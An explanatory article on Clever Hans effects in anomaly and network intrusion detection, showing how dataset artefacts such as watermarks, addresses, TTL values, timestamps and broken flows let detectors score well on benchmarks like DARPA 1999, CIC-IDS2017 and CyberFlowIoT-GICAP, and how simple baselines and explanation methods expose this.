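# Clever Hans effects in anomaly detection: how detectors succeed on spurious artefacts and how explanations reveal it

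## What a Clever Hans effect is and why test scores miss it

A Clever Hans effect occurs when a machine-learning model gives correct outputs on its test data for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers have found it in image classifiers, network security and anomaly detection. Anomaly detection is the branch of machine learning that picks out unusual cases, such as a cracked part on a production line, a fraudulent payment or network traffic from an intruder. An affected detector can score close to perfect on a benchmark (a public dataset on which researchers compare methods) and then miss much of what its builders wanted it to find.

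The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed to crowds in Berlin in 1904. Hans could apparently add, read and work out dates, and he answered by tapping a hoof. That September a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched closely for tricks and found none. Von Osten probably wasn't using any. The commission also ran five tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans did badly on those, and the commission recorded a misworded instruction as a possible explanation.

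In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports testing the horse with and without a questioner who knew the answer. Shown a card with a number on it, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when nobody did. In tests with large blinders, he was correct 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Hans was responding to changes in posture. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking and jerked their heads up slightly as the taps reached the right number, at which point he stopped. Ordinary exhibitions supplied this cue every time, so repeating them would only have produced more correct answers.

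### The watermark in PASCAL VOC

The best-known machine-learning case also involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs in which a program must recognise twenty kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on it: a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older design that summarises small image patches statistically, and a deep neural network. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first, was almost the same on horses, at 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. The older classifier did about as well on cars and trains, so its horse score did not stand out.

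Using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a model's output back to the pixels, the researchers found that the two classifiers nonetheless relied on different parts of the images. The neural network used the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a photographer's watermark. When the researchers erased the watermark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

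Nobody noticed the mark for almost a decade. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that it got into the data because a program had gathered the images from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright notice.

A mark on a fifth of the images can't by itself explain a score of 80%. Many of the other horse pictures came from jumping competitions, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the hurdles also served as a cue. They then clustered the neural network's heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an output, and found that the network too relied on an artefact, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding along the image border.

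### Artefacts, shortcuts and the effect itself

An *artefact*, such as the watermark, is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people made, recorded, labelled or processed the data, rather than from the thing they want to detect. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses an artefact or some other incidental cue, works on the benchmark, and fails when the cue is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar definition.

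Incidental cues can arise even when data is collected carefully. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that skewed sampling creates. For example, waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, while a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. A model can use either as a shortcut. Whether a cue counts as incidental depends on the task, since someone classifying habitats should use the water.

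A Clever Hans effect occurs when a model reaches correct answers on the wrong grounds, usually by following a rule called a shortcut. The survey treats the two terms as equivalent, which is slightly too narrow for anomaly detectors. The terms are worth keeping separate because the effect can arise even when the data contain no artefact. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found detectors that flagged the right images while responding to the wrong pixels, and they attributed this mainly to the structure of the detectors.

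### How an anomaly detector works

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, suppose normal data follow a probability density p(x), which is high where normal examples are common and low where they are rare. Anomalies are then the inputs for which p(x) is below a small cut-off.

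In practice, nobody knows p(x), so a detector has to use examples to estimate it, or something that ranks inputs in a similar order. The detector uses this estimate to give each input an *anomaly score* s(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs. The negative logarithm, s(x) = −log p(x), is a common choice. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ, that is, if s(x) ≥ τ. Lowering τ catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A bank might set τ so that the number of alarms each day roughly matches the number of cases its fraud analysts can handle.

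Most anomaly detectors learn from normal examples only, or almost only, and this makes them *one-class detectors*. Labelled anomalies are scarce, and the few that people do have rarely cover everything that could go wrong. The common designs fall into three families:

- Density-based detectors estimate how common an input is among the normal examples and give rare inputs a high score.
- Reconstruction-based detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal examples, and score an input by how far its rebuilt copy differs from the original.
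- Boundary-based detectors learn an envelope around the normal examples and treat whatever falls outside it as anomalous.

Many network intrusion detectors instead learn from labelled attacks and labelled harmless traffic, which makes the task ordinary classification. Ruff and colleagues don't count this as anomaly detection in the strict sense if the labelled attacks are supposed to represent all attacks. Training a classifier favours any feature that separates the two labels, so the classifier can learn to rely on an artefact tied to the attack label. A detector trained only on normal data can't learn that association because it has no attack labels, but an artefact can still make it look better than it is. If every attack in the test set comes from a machine that never appears in the normal recordings, the unfamiliar address alone may raise the attacks' anomaly scores.

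Some anomaly detectors also learn from examples of anomalies, and they can learn to rely on a watermark, much as a classifier can. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector trained with photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, as the normal class and horse images from PASCAL VOC as the anomalies. Its heatmaps highlighted the watermarks, and it also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

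### Flows, ports and scores

Intrusion detectors often work from *flows*, which are summary records of individual network conversations. Each flow includes the addresses and ports at either end, the duration, and the number and size of the packets. A *port* is a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer the traffic is for. A *capture session* is one continuous recording of network traffic, usually stored as a single PCAP (packet capture) file. A dataset may combine several sessions.

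Researchers grade detectors with a handful of measures. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right. *Recall* is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of these two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three depend on the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 50%, whatever the proportion of anomalies. When anomalies are very rare, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. For example, among a million flows with 100 attacks, a false-alarm rate of 1% still means about 10,000 false alarms.

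Suppose a dataset of 1,000 flows contains 100 attacks. Of these, 98 come from a single address, which sends no harmless flows. A detector that flags only flows from that address raises 98 alarms, all of them right, so its precision is 98/98 = 1.00. It catches 98 of the 100 attacks, so its recall is 0.98. Its F1 is 2 × 1.00 × 0.98 / 1.98, or 0.99. If flagged flows score 1 and all others 0, its AUROC is also 0.99.

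Then the attacker moves to another machine. The rule now gives every flow the same score, because it contains no information about what an attack looks like. It raises no alarms, so recall is zero, and AUROC drops to 0.50.

The example is realistic. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that in a benchmark of traffic from networked household and industrial devices, one machine produced 99.50% of the 680,865 attack flows in six categories. Addresses can also change without an attacker doing anything. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) points out that they may look predictive in a fixed network but become unreliable once the network assigns them dynamically or many machines share one.

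Blocking a known bad address is a respectable defence, but a blocklist does this without machine learning, and people read an F1 of 0.99 as evidence that the detector recognises attacks.

### Why a held-out test set can't reveal it

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure performance on the other. This exposes a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split puts the artefact in both parts. If 300 of the 1,000 flows above are held out, they will contain about 30 attacks, of which about 29 come from the same address, and F1 will again be around 0.99. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time, and the score is misleadingly high each time.

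This problem arises whenever the intended rule and the shortcut give the same output on nearly every input that a given way of collecting data produces. Any score computed from those outputs will then be nearly the same for both rules. A larger test set collected the same way doesn't help, because it only measures the same misleading quantity more precisely.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem, in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so the test score can't show which one the network has learned. When the researchers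 broke the link between location and object, performance fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had learned location.

Pfungst did the same for the horse with number cards, which separated the correct answer from the questioner's knowledge of it. In the exhibitions, the questioner had always known the answer.

*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Clever Hans effect in network intrusion detection. A model that used only ports, addresses and timestamps reached an F1 of 0.984, averaged over the classes, on the Kitsune dataset. Kitsune combines recordings from separate capture sessions, one per attack type, so the timestamp identified the session and therefore the label. Without the timestamp, F1 fell to 0.662. The drop measures how much the model's score depended on this artefact, at least when the model had only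 ports and addresses to use instead.

Somebody has to suspect the timestamp before they can remove it, and in this case an explanation method pointed to it. Otherwise, people tend to discover the problem late. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so performance stays high until the model is used in a new environment. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, find the same problem in models trained without labels and conclude that test performance is an insufficient indicator of an anomaly detector's quality.

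### Why anomaly detection is especially exposed

An anomaly detector is harder to test than a horse classifier, which can be tested on more horses, because it has to respond to anomalies that may be new to everyone. A sample of known anomalies cannot represent these. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual tests can therefore strongly underestimate or overestimate how well a detector works.

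Ruff and colleagues describe the usual sources of anomalies for benchmarks. Some builders take a collection of ordinary images and treat one class as normal and the rest as anomalous. Others corrupt normal examples artificially. The best option is to collect real anomalies and have an expert label them, but no collection covers the full variety of real faults, and fraudsters and intruders change their methods to avoid detection.

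Network attacks in benchmarks are often staged, and the staging leaves artefacts in the data. In the device benchmark with the single attacking machine, the experimenters recorded harmless traffic first and then ran the attack types one after another on later days, so the date alone largely separates them. More broadly, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identifies ten pitfalls that can make systems look better than they are, and finds them prevalent in security research.

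Even a perfect score does not reveal which rule a detector uses. Ruff and colleagues tested a detector from each of the three families on handwritten digits with the pixels inverted in two vertical stripes. All three reached an AUROC of 100%. According to the heatmaps, the density-based detector responded to the stripes but also to parts of the digit itself. The boundary-based detector responded mainly to vertical edges, and the reconstruction-based one responded partly to the corners of the image, where there was no anomaly.

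## How intrusion datasets give the label away

Organisations rarely publish their network traffic because it contains private messages and its attacks are hard to identify. Many public intrusion datasets therefore come from a test bed, a small network on which researchers run scripts that imitate ordinary users and then launch attacks at times they choose. Labelling should be easy because the researchers know what they launched.

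Artefacts that coincide with the label can get into intrusion datasets in several common ways. Researchers may send all the attacks from one machine, so its address identifies them, or record attacks and ordinary traffic on different days, so the date identifies the attacks. The machines that generate the attacks may fill in packet headers differently from those that generate the background traffic. The software that turns packets into flows may cut connections in the wrong place, or the labelling script may mark harmless flows as attacks. Finally, whoever trains the detector may put flows from one capture session into both the training and the test data, so the test contains near-copies of the training examples.

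### Header values in the DARPA 1999 data

Header values that give attacks away have been a known problem for more than twenty years. In 1999 MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a public competition for intrusion detectors, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test bed that imitated a small government site and was attacked more than 200 times, with 58 types of attack. The laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* includes three weeks of training traffic, two of them free of attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn from them. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch, when limited to ten false alarms a day.

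Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, ran the same test on a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training it recorded which values that byte took, and during testing it raised an alarm at any new value, unless another anomaly had occurred in the previous minute. The version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the whole test, which is about as good as the leading entries.

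The simulated internet was so small that an unfamiliar source address was a strong sign of an attack. This was true even for public web and mail servers, which in reality receive connections from unfamiliar addresses all day. In the attack-free weeks, outside machines connected from only 29 different addresses, compared with 24,924 on a university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded.

The *time-to-live* (TTL) field, a counter in each packet that routers lower so that lost packets eventually expire, also revealed attacks. Many attack packets had a TTL exactly one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to the simulation generating attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even where both used the same address. The one-byte detector caught 24 attacks from the TTL alone, with four false alarms. The attack-free traffic contained only 9 different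 TTL values, compared with 177 in the university traffic, so anything from another machine looked anomalous.

To find out how much the artefacts mattered, Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of university traffic and shifted the timestamps so that both seemed to arrive together. If A_S is the set of values that a field takes in the simulation and A_R the set it takes in the real traffic, a detector trained on the mixture sees

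A_M = A_S ∪ A_R

and raises an alarm only at values outside both sets. Where the simulation had too little variety, the real traffic supplied it. The TTL version of the one-byte detector now caught 5 attacks with 43 false alarms, and the version that read the third address byte caught none.

Mahoney and Chan then put five serious detectors through the same procedure, counting a detection as legitimate if the field that triggered the alarm had something to do with the attack. LERAD, which learns rules about normal connections, caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, 49 of them legitimately. In the mixed traffic it caught 30, 25 of them legitimately. The legitimate share rose for all five detectors. But LERAD also lost about half of its legitimate detections, so part of the drop from 87 to 30 came from real signs of attack getting lost in more varied traffic. Mahoney and Chan admit that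 their judgements were somewhat subjective, and all the real traffic came from one server. Six years later Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, recovered many of the known artefacts with a different tool and also found extreme variation over time.

### Broken flows and wrong labels in CIC-IDS2017

Later test beds were larger and more varied. CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains over 2.8 million flows in 15 classes and became one of the standard benchmarks. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) re-examined its raw packets and examined the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that had turned them into flows.

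A TCP connection ends once both sides have sent a packet with a FIN flag, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually only two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. Engelen and colleagues call these fragments "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of the dataset.

An appendix to an attack contains no part of the attack itself, yet a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, could identify which attack an appendix belonged to. It used details such as header length and initial window size (how much data a machine reports it can receive), which reflected the software that had launched the attack. For some attacks, it classified the appendices more reliably than the real attack flows.

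The labelling was also crude. A flow counted as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during the attack's time window, whatever it contained. Many such flows carried no data from the attacker because the connection had failed or stayed empty. After repairing the flows, Engelen and colleagues set these aside, which cut the password-guessing attacks on a website from 1,365 flows to 151 and the botnet traffic from 2,208 to 738.

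A failure in the experiment gave away the botnet label. The controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines, and the random forest learned to recognise the reset packets that go with a failed connection. This shortcut worked poorly. F1 for the botnet class was 0.60 on the original data, compared with 0.99 on the repaired data. Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both because harmless flows and a few large attack classes dominate the average.

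The 0.99 for botnets also calls for some caution. Engelen and colleagues counted the rejected connections as harmless for this experiment, and the *absence* of reset packets then became an important feature of botnet traffic. The model may therefore still have relied partly on how the experiment went wrong.

The results are more encouraging for Slowhttptest, a slow denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by sending pieces of a request at long intervals. The repair removed almost 70% of the flows in this class, and the random forest switched from an irrelevant rule to a sensible one that uses the time between packets, as a human analyst would. F1 hardly reflected this change, moving only from 0.98 to 0.99.

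In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They report errors at every stage of creating both datasets: running the attacks, computing the features, documenting the work and labelling the flows. Nobody had published the labelling rules, so Liu and colleagues had to reverse-engineer them. In the accompanying repository, *CNS2022 Code*, they tell users to delete a stray capture file that duplicates flows because it contains the previous day's traffic. If the duplicates remain, a random split can put the same conversation in both the training and test sets.

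### Design smells in seven datasets

Datasets from more than one institute have these faults. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 65 attack classes in seven widely cited datasets. They grouped flows with nearly the same byte counts and destination port, then looked up an example from each group in the raw packets.

"Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets" describes six "design smells", a term adapted from software engineering for signs of a questionable choice that may or may not do harm. Three make attack traffic too easy to recognise: attacks with too little variety, attacks that failed and left only trivial traffic, and features that separate a class for reasons unrelated to the attack. Two concern labels, which can be unclear or wrong. The last is artificial variety caused by network faults such as dropped packets,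 which can make an easy task look harder than it is.

Flood and colleagues also devised an automatic check for features that give away the class. For each attack class C, they trained a random forest to separate it from the background using one feature at a time, and recorded the best result:

HDF(C) = maxᵢ F1(feature i)

A value of 1 means that a single feature is enough to identify the class. In CIC-IDS2017, the result was 0.96 or higher for nine of the twelve classes that Flood and colleagues could score. This doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact, since a flood of requests might really differ from other traffic in one respect. But the researchers saw few connections between the highest-scoring features and how the attacks worked. For example, initial window size identifies a flooding attack called DoS Hulk almost perfectly in the 2018 dataset but doesn't identify any Hulk flows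 in the 2017 dataset.

TTL is also an artefact in UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset in which TTL and protocol features alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. According to Flood and colleagues, the TTL values seem to reveal operating systems, and the mix of operating systems differed between the attacked machines and those that received ordinary traffic.

Lack of variety can also give the label away. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 requested the same default web page, so in 97% of the unbroken attack flows the server's reply was within about 1% of 11,595 bytes. Replies of that size never occur in the harmless traffic. LUCID, a neural-network detector that takes 100 inputs per flow, reached an F1 of 0.997 on this data. Flood and colleagues matched that score with a random forest that takes three inputs (duration and two measures of size). This benchmark therefore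 can't show whether LUCID's complexity helps, though LUCID may still be useful on a real network.

They also tested CADE, a system that learns from ordinary traffic and two kinds of attack and must then recognise a third kind as unfamiliar. The experiment used the 2018 dataset, in which each attack happens within a short period, and CADE's creators had kept the timestamp as an input. Removing it cut F1 from 0.9999 to 0.0537 on infiltration attacks and from 0.8687 to 0.1214 on password guessing over SSH, a remote-login service.

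CADE seems to have needed the timestamp mainly when the rest of the data was faulty. On a corrected version of the data, it still reached 0.9964 on infiltration without timestamps and 0.9987 on the Hulk flood. It did badly only on SSH guessing, where its score fell from 0.4968 to zero. These results are more mixed than Flood and colleagues' conclusion that performance is severely degraded in every set-up except the original one.

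Few researchers who use these benchmarks seem to check for these problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023 and, in all but a few, found no evidence that anyone had audited the raw traffic. The datasets are still in use. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses the two CIC datasets, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, which descends from the DARPA data.

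### Addresses and dates in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP

New datasets can have the same problems as older ones. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a benchmark of traffic from networked devices published in 2026, one machine sent nearly all the attacks. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, September 2026) audits the dataset and measures how much its artefacts help different kinds of model.

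The dataset contains 3,617,388 flows. Of these, 849,395 come from a recording of only harmless traffic and the rest from 126 capture sessions, which include 741,907 attack flows in seven categories. Outside one category, ARP spoofing, 99.50% of the attack flows came from one machine. In ARP spoofing, a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker tricks devices on a local network into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. Almost all the flows labelled as ARP spoofing therefore come from the victims (30 deceived devices and a data hub).

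Roy and Minu sorted the features into groups and trained each model on four combinations:

- everything except timestamps (75 features), including six host identifiers such as addresses, two ports, and 12 application and protocol fields
- the same set without the host identifiers (69 features)
- behaviour only, meaning volumes, durations, packet sizes, time gaps and TCP flags (55 features)
- behaviour plus six timestamps (61 features)

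The main experiments use three random seeds and split the data by session, with about 80% of each attack's sessions for training and the rest for testing. The main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Macro-F1 (%), mean ± standard deviation | All but timestamps | Host identifiers removed | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
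|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

Timestamps raise LightGBM's average from 92.58% to 99.28% and do nothing for the linear model. Roy and Minu explain this by the form of the two models. They write a set of trees as

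f(x, t) = Σₖ wₖ · 1[startₖ ≤ t ≤ endₖ] · ∏ⱼ 1[xⱼ ≤ θⱼₖ]

Here t is the time of the flow, the xⱼ are its behavioural features, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each term k adds its weight wₖ only if the flow falls inside a certain time window and its features lie below certain thresholds θⱼₖ. The trees can therefore apply one rule to Tuesday's traffic and another to Wednesday's. A linear model has the form

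f(x, t) = w·x + wₜt + b

and has to give time a single weight wₜ for the whole dataset. All it can express is that flows become steadily more suspicious, or steadily less so, as time goes on.

The recording order shows why that is useless here. The purely harmless traffic came first, then the sessions for each attack in turn. The share of attack flows in these sessions was 62% for denial of service, 86% for ARP spoofing, 0.1% for MQTT injection (an attack on a messaging protocol for devices), 39% for network scanning, 0.7% for password guessing, 32% for SQL injection (an attack on databases) and 0.15% for DNS beaconing. A straight line can't fit these rises and falls, but a decision tree can split at each one.

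Splitting by session doesn't prevent this, because the test sessions for an attack come from the same period as its training sessions.

### Does the evidence support the conclusions?

The averages in the table are less reliable than they look. LightGBM's score on behaviour alone has a standard deviation of 8.18 points across three runs, which is more than the 6.7 points it gains from timestamps or the 4.5 points gained by dropping ports and protocol fields. Roy and Minu conclude from the 4.5-point gain that those fields make models overfit to the test bed.

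Three different models have exactly the same spread on behavioural features alone, so most of that spread probably comes from which sessions happened to be in the test set. If every feature set was tested on the same three splits, the gains could still be consistent from run to run. Roy and Minu don't publish the run-by-run differences that would show whether they are.

The evidence for the timestamp shortcut is much stronger for ARP spoofing alone. LightGBM detects 35.66% of these flows using only behavioural features and 99.50% with timestamps added, and both figures vary by less than half a percentage point between runs. Behavioural features help little because intercepted traffic looks much like ordinary local traffic. The date is far more informative, since flagging every flow in the ARP-spoofing sessions would be correct 86% of the time.

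The neural network's drop to 84.07% with timestamps seems to come from a single bad run. Its recall on denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.52% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.57. Since recall can't exceed 100%, two of the runs must have been close to 100% and the other near 18%.

Removing the host identifiers lowered macro-F1 by 0.29 points for LightGBM and by at most 0.53 for any model, far less than the 99.50% would lead one to expect. The models may still have relied on the attacker's address when it was available. LightGBM catches more than 99.9% of denial-of-service, scanning and SQL injection flows from behaviour alone, so a model that lost the address could use behaviour instead and score the same. Testing this would require attacks from other machines, and the dataset has very few of those.

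In *DNS beaconing*, an infected device keeps in touch with its controller by sending small, regular queries to the internet's name-lookup system. With all features except timestamps, the tree-based models and the neural network caught 27.78% of the beacons. With only behavioural features, no model caught any. Roy and Minu say the models had memorised the attacker's address, which the behavioural features leave out.

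But the behaviour-only set also lacks ports and protocol fields, and the paper doesn't report beacon recall with only the host identifiers removed. Also, if the beacons came from the attacker's address and the models had memorised it, recall should have been much higher than 28%. It isn't clear that the beacons came from that address, because outside ARP spoofing, 3,436 attack flows came from other machines, more than twice the number of beacon flows (1,611).

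The zero is plausible because a single beacon is a lookup of 60 to 80 bytes with an ordinary duration, among more than a million harmless flows. Beacons differ from those flows by recurring regularly, but a record of one flow doesn't contain that pattern.

### Flows from one session in training and test

Flows from one capture session share a network, a set of devices and often an attack tool with fixed settings. If a random split puts flows from the same session in both the training and test sets, a model can do well by memorising the session. Roy and Minu measured this *session leakage* by retraining LightGBM on randomly split flows. Attack recall rose by 12.89 points with all features except timestamps, by 14.00 with the host identifiers removed, and by 5.19 with behavioural features alone. With timestamps included, recall hardly changed because it was already above 99%.

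Random splitting did not raise macro-F1, the paper's own main measure, although the paper concludes that it substantially inflates measured performance. Where recall rose by 14 points, macro-F1 moved from 88.07% to 88.00%. On behaviour alone, macro-F1 fell by almost four points, because precision on attacks dropped from 86.78% to 73.44%. A model that had memorised its test sessions ought to raise fewer false alarms, so something else must also be affecting the results.

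The difference arises partly because the two kinds of split produce different mixtures of attacks. A random split keeps each attack's share of the data roughly constant. A session split doesn't, because ARP spoofing has only eight sessions, and one more or less in the test set changes its share a lot. When LightGBM uses behaviour alone, its recall under the session split is 94.4% if each attack is weighted by its number of flows in the whole dataset. Its recall under random splitting was 94.45%. The five-point gain on behaviour can therefore be explained without leakage. The session splits probably just contained more ARP spoofing, which is hard to detect.

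At least part of the 14-point gain could still come from leakage, but Roy and Minu don't report the recall for each attack, which the same calculation would need. Splitting by session remains safer, although the training and test sets still share the attacker's machine, the dates and the attack tools. Flood and colleagues go further and recommend never taking training and test attacks from the same class of the same dataset.

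## Simple rules and correlation checks that reveal artefacts

Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector did about as well as the leading entries on the DARPA data, though nobody would use it to protect a network. It was useful because it showed how little a detector had to do to score well on that test. Researchers can run the same check on almost any benchmark by writing a very simple rule, running it on the same data as the complex detector, and comparing the scores.

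If the simple rule scores as well as the complex detector, the benchmark gives no evidence that the detector has learned anything more than the rule. The detector may still work differently, because two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. Finding out what it uses requires examining the detector itself.

A simple rule may succeed because the data contain an artefact, or because the anomalies are genuine but very easy to spot. The scores look the same in both cases, so people usually have to check the raw data to find out which.

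### Kitsune and the boxplot rule

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* applies this check to Kitsune, an intrusion detector released with the dataset of the same name. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, neural networks that reconstruct their input. These feed a final autoencoder that detects anomalies.

The test data were a 119-minute recording of a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. The experimenters had staged the activation and early spread of Mirai, malware that takes over such devices and links them into a botnet.

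For comparison, the researchers used the boxplot method, a common way to find outliers. Its only input was the number of packets in a sliding ten-second window. From attack-free traffic they calculated the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the counts fall, and the interquartile range IQR = Q₃ − Q₁. The two thresholds are

τ_low = Q₁ − 1.5 × IQR

τ_high = Q₃ + 1.5 × IQR

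The rule marks packets as malicious whenever the count is outside this range. For example, if Q₁ were 900 packets and Q₃ were 1,100, it would raise an alarm for counts below 600 or above 1,400.

The boxplot rule reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.968 for Kitsune. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the rule's recall was 0.996 and Kitsune's was 0.882. With no false positives, the rule's recall was still 0.996, while Kitsune's fell to 0.873.

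The rule does so well because the packet rate changes sharply when the attack begins. All harmless activity also seems to stop at that moment, 74 minutes into the recording, even though the network has twelve devices. The researchers suspect that someone merged separate recordings. If so, almost anything that differs between the recordings would help identify the attack.

Packet rate is a plausible signal, since an infected device may well send more traffic than usual. But a real infection would probably account for a tiny share of a network's packets, and this rule would then miss it. The researchers argue that this experiment can't justify the computation 13 autoencoders require, especially on the small devices for which Kitsune was designed. They don't suggest using the rule against Mirai or claim that Kitsune would fail on other attacks. Other researchers extracted a decision tree from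 Kitsune to investigate what it relies on.

The same researchers checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including the lack of a suitable baseline. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. The reviewers found clear spurious correlations in 20%, but this is probably an underestimate because they couldn't always identify such correlations when a paper didn't try to explain its model's decisions. The researchers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

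### One line of code for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a server's load each minute. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) call an anomaly detection problem trivial if one line of MATLAB can solve it using only basic operations such as means, maximums and differences. They applied this definition to the most cited benchmark, a collection of 367 series from Yahoo.

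Their simplest rule flags any point where the series changes by more than a constant b:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > b

Suppose the readings are 10, 11, 10, 12, 11, 30, 11, 10. The absolute changes are 1, 1, 2, 1, 19, 19 and 1. With b = 10, the rule flags only the jump to 30 and the return from it. Without the absolute value, it would flag only the jump up.

A fuller version also takes into account how much the series normally varies. Writing dₜ for the change |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|, it raises an alarm if

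dₜ > u × mean(d) + c × std(d) + b

where the mean and standard deviation cover a moving window of k points, u is either 0 or 1, and c is a multiplier. Rules of this kind solved 316 of the 367 series, or 86.1%. For 193 of them, the constant b was enough.

The 86.1% is not a fair estimate of how well such a rule would work in practice, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series. A working detector has to fix its settings before it sees the anomalies. This matters less for the 193 series that needed only b, because their anomalies are the largest jumps. A detector that scored each point by the size of its jump would rank those anomalies highest without tuning.

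Operators may want to find spikes, so a detector that relies on them isn't necessarily a Clever Hans. But a benchmark this easy can't distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one.

The position of the anomalies is closer to a true artefact. In Yahoo's real-world series, many anomalies come near the end, and Wu and Keogh report the same problem in NASA's spacecraft data. They suggest this is because many machines run until they fail, after which there is nothing left to record. A program that always flagged the last point would have an excellent chance of being right, and a detector whose scores drifted upwards over time would also benefit.

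Labelling errors make the scores still harder to interpret. A widely used series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies. One is labelled as the city's marathon, but Wu and Keogh attribute it to a clock change on the same day. They also found at least seven unlabelled events, such as Independence Day, that deserved a label just as much, so a detector could find all of these and still score zero.

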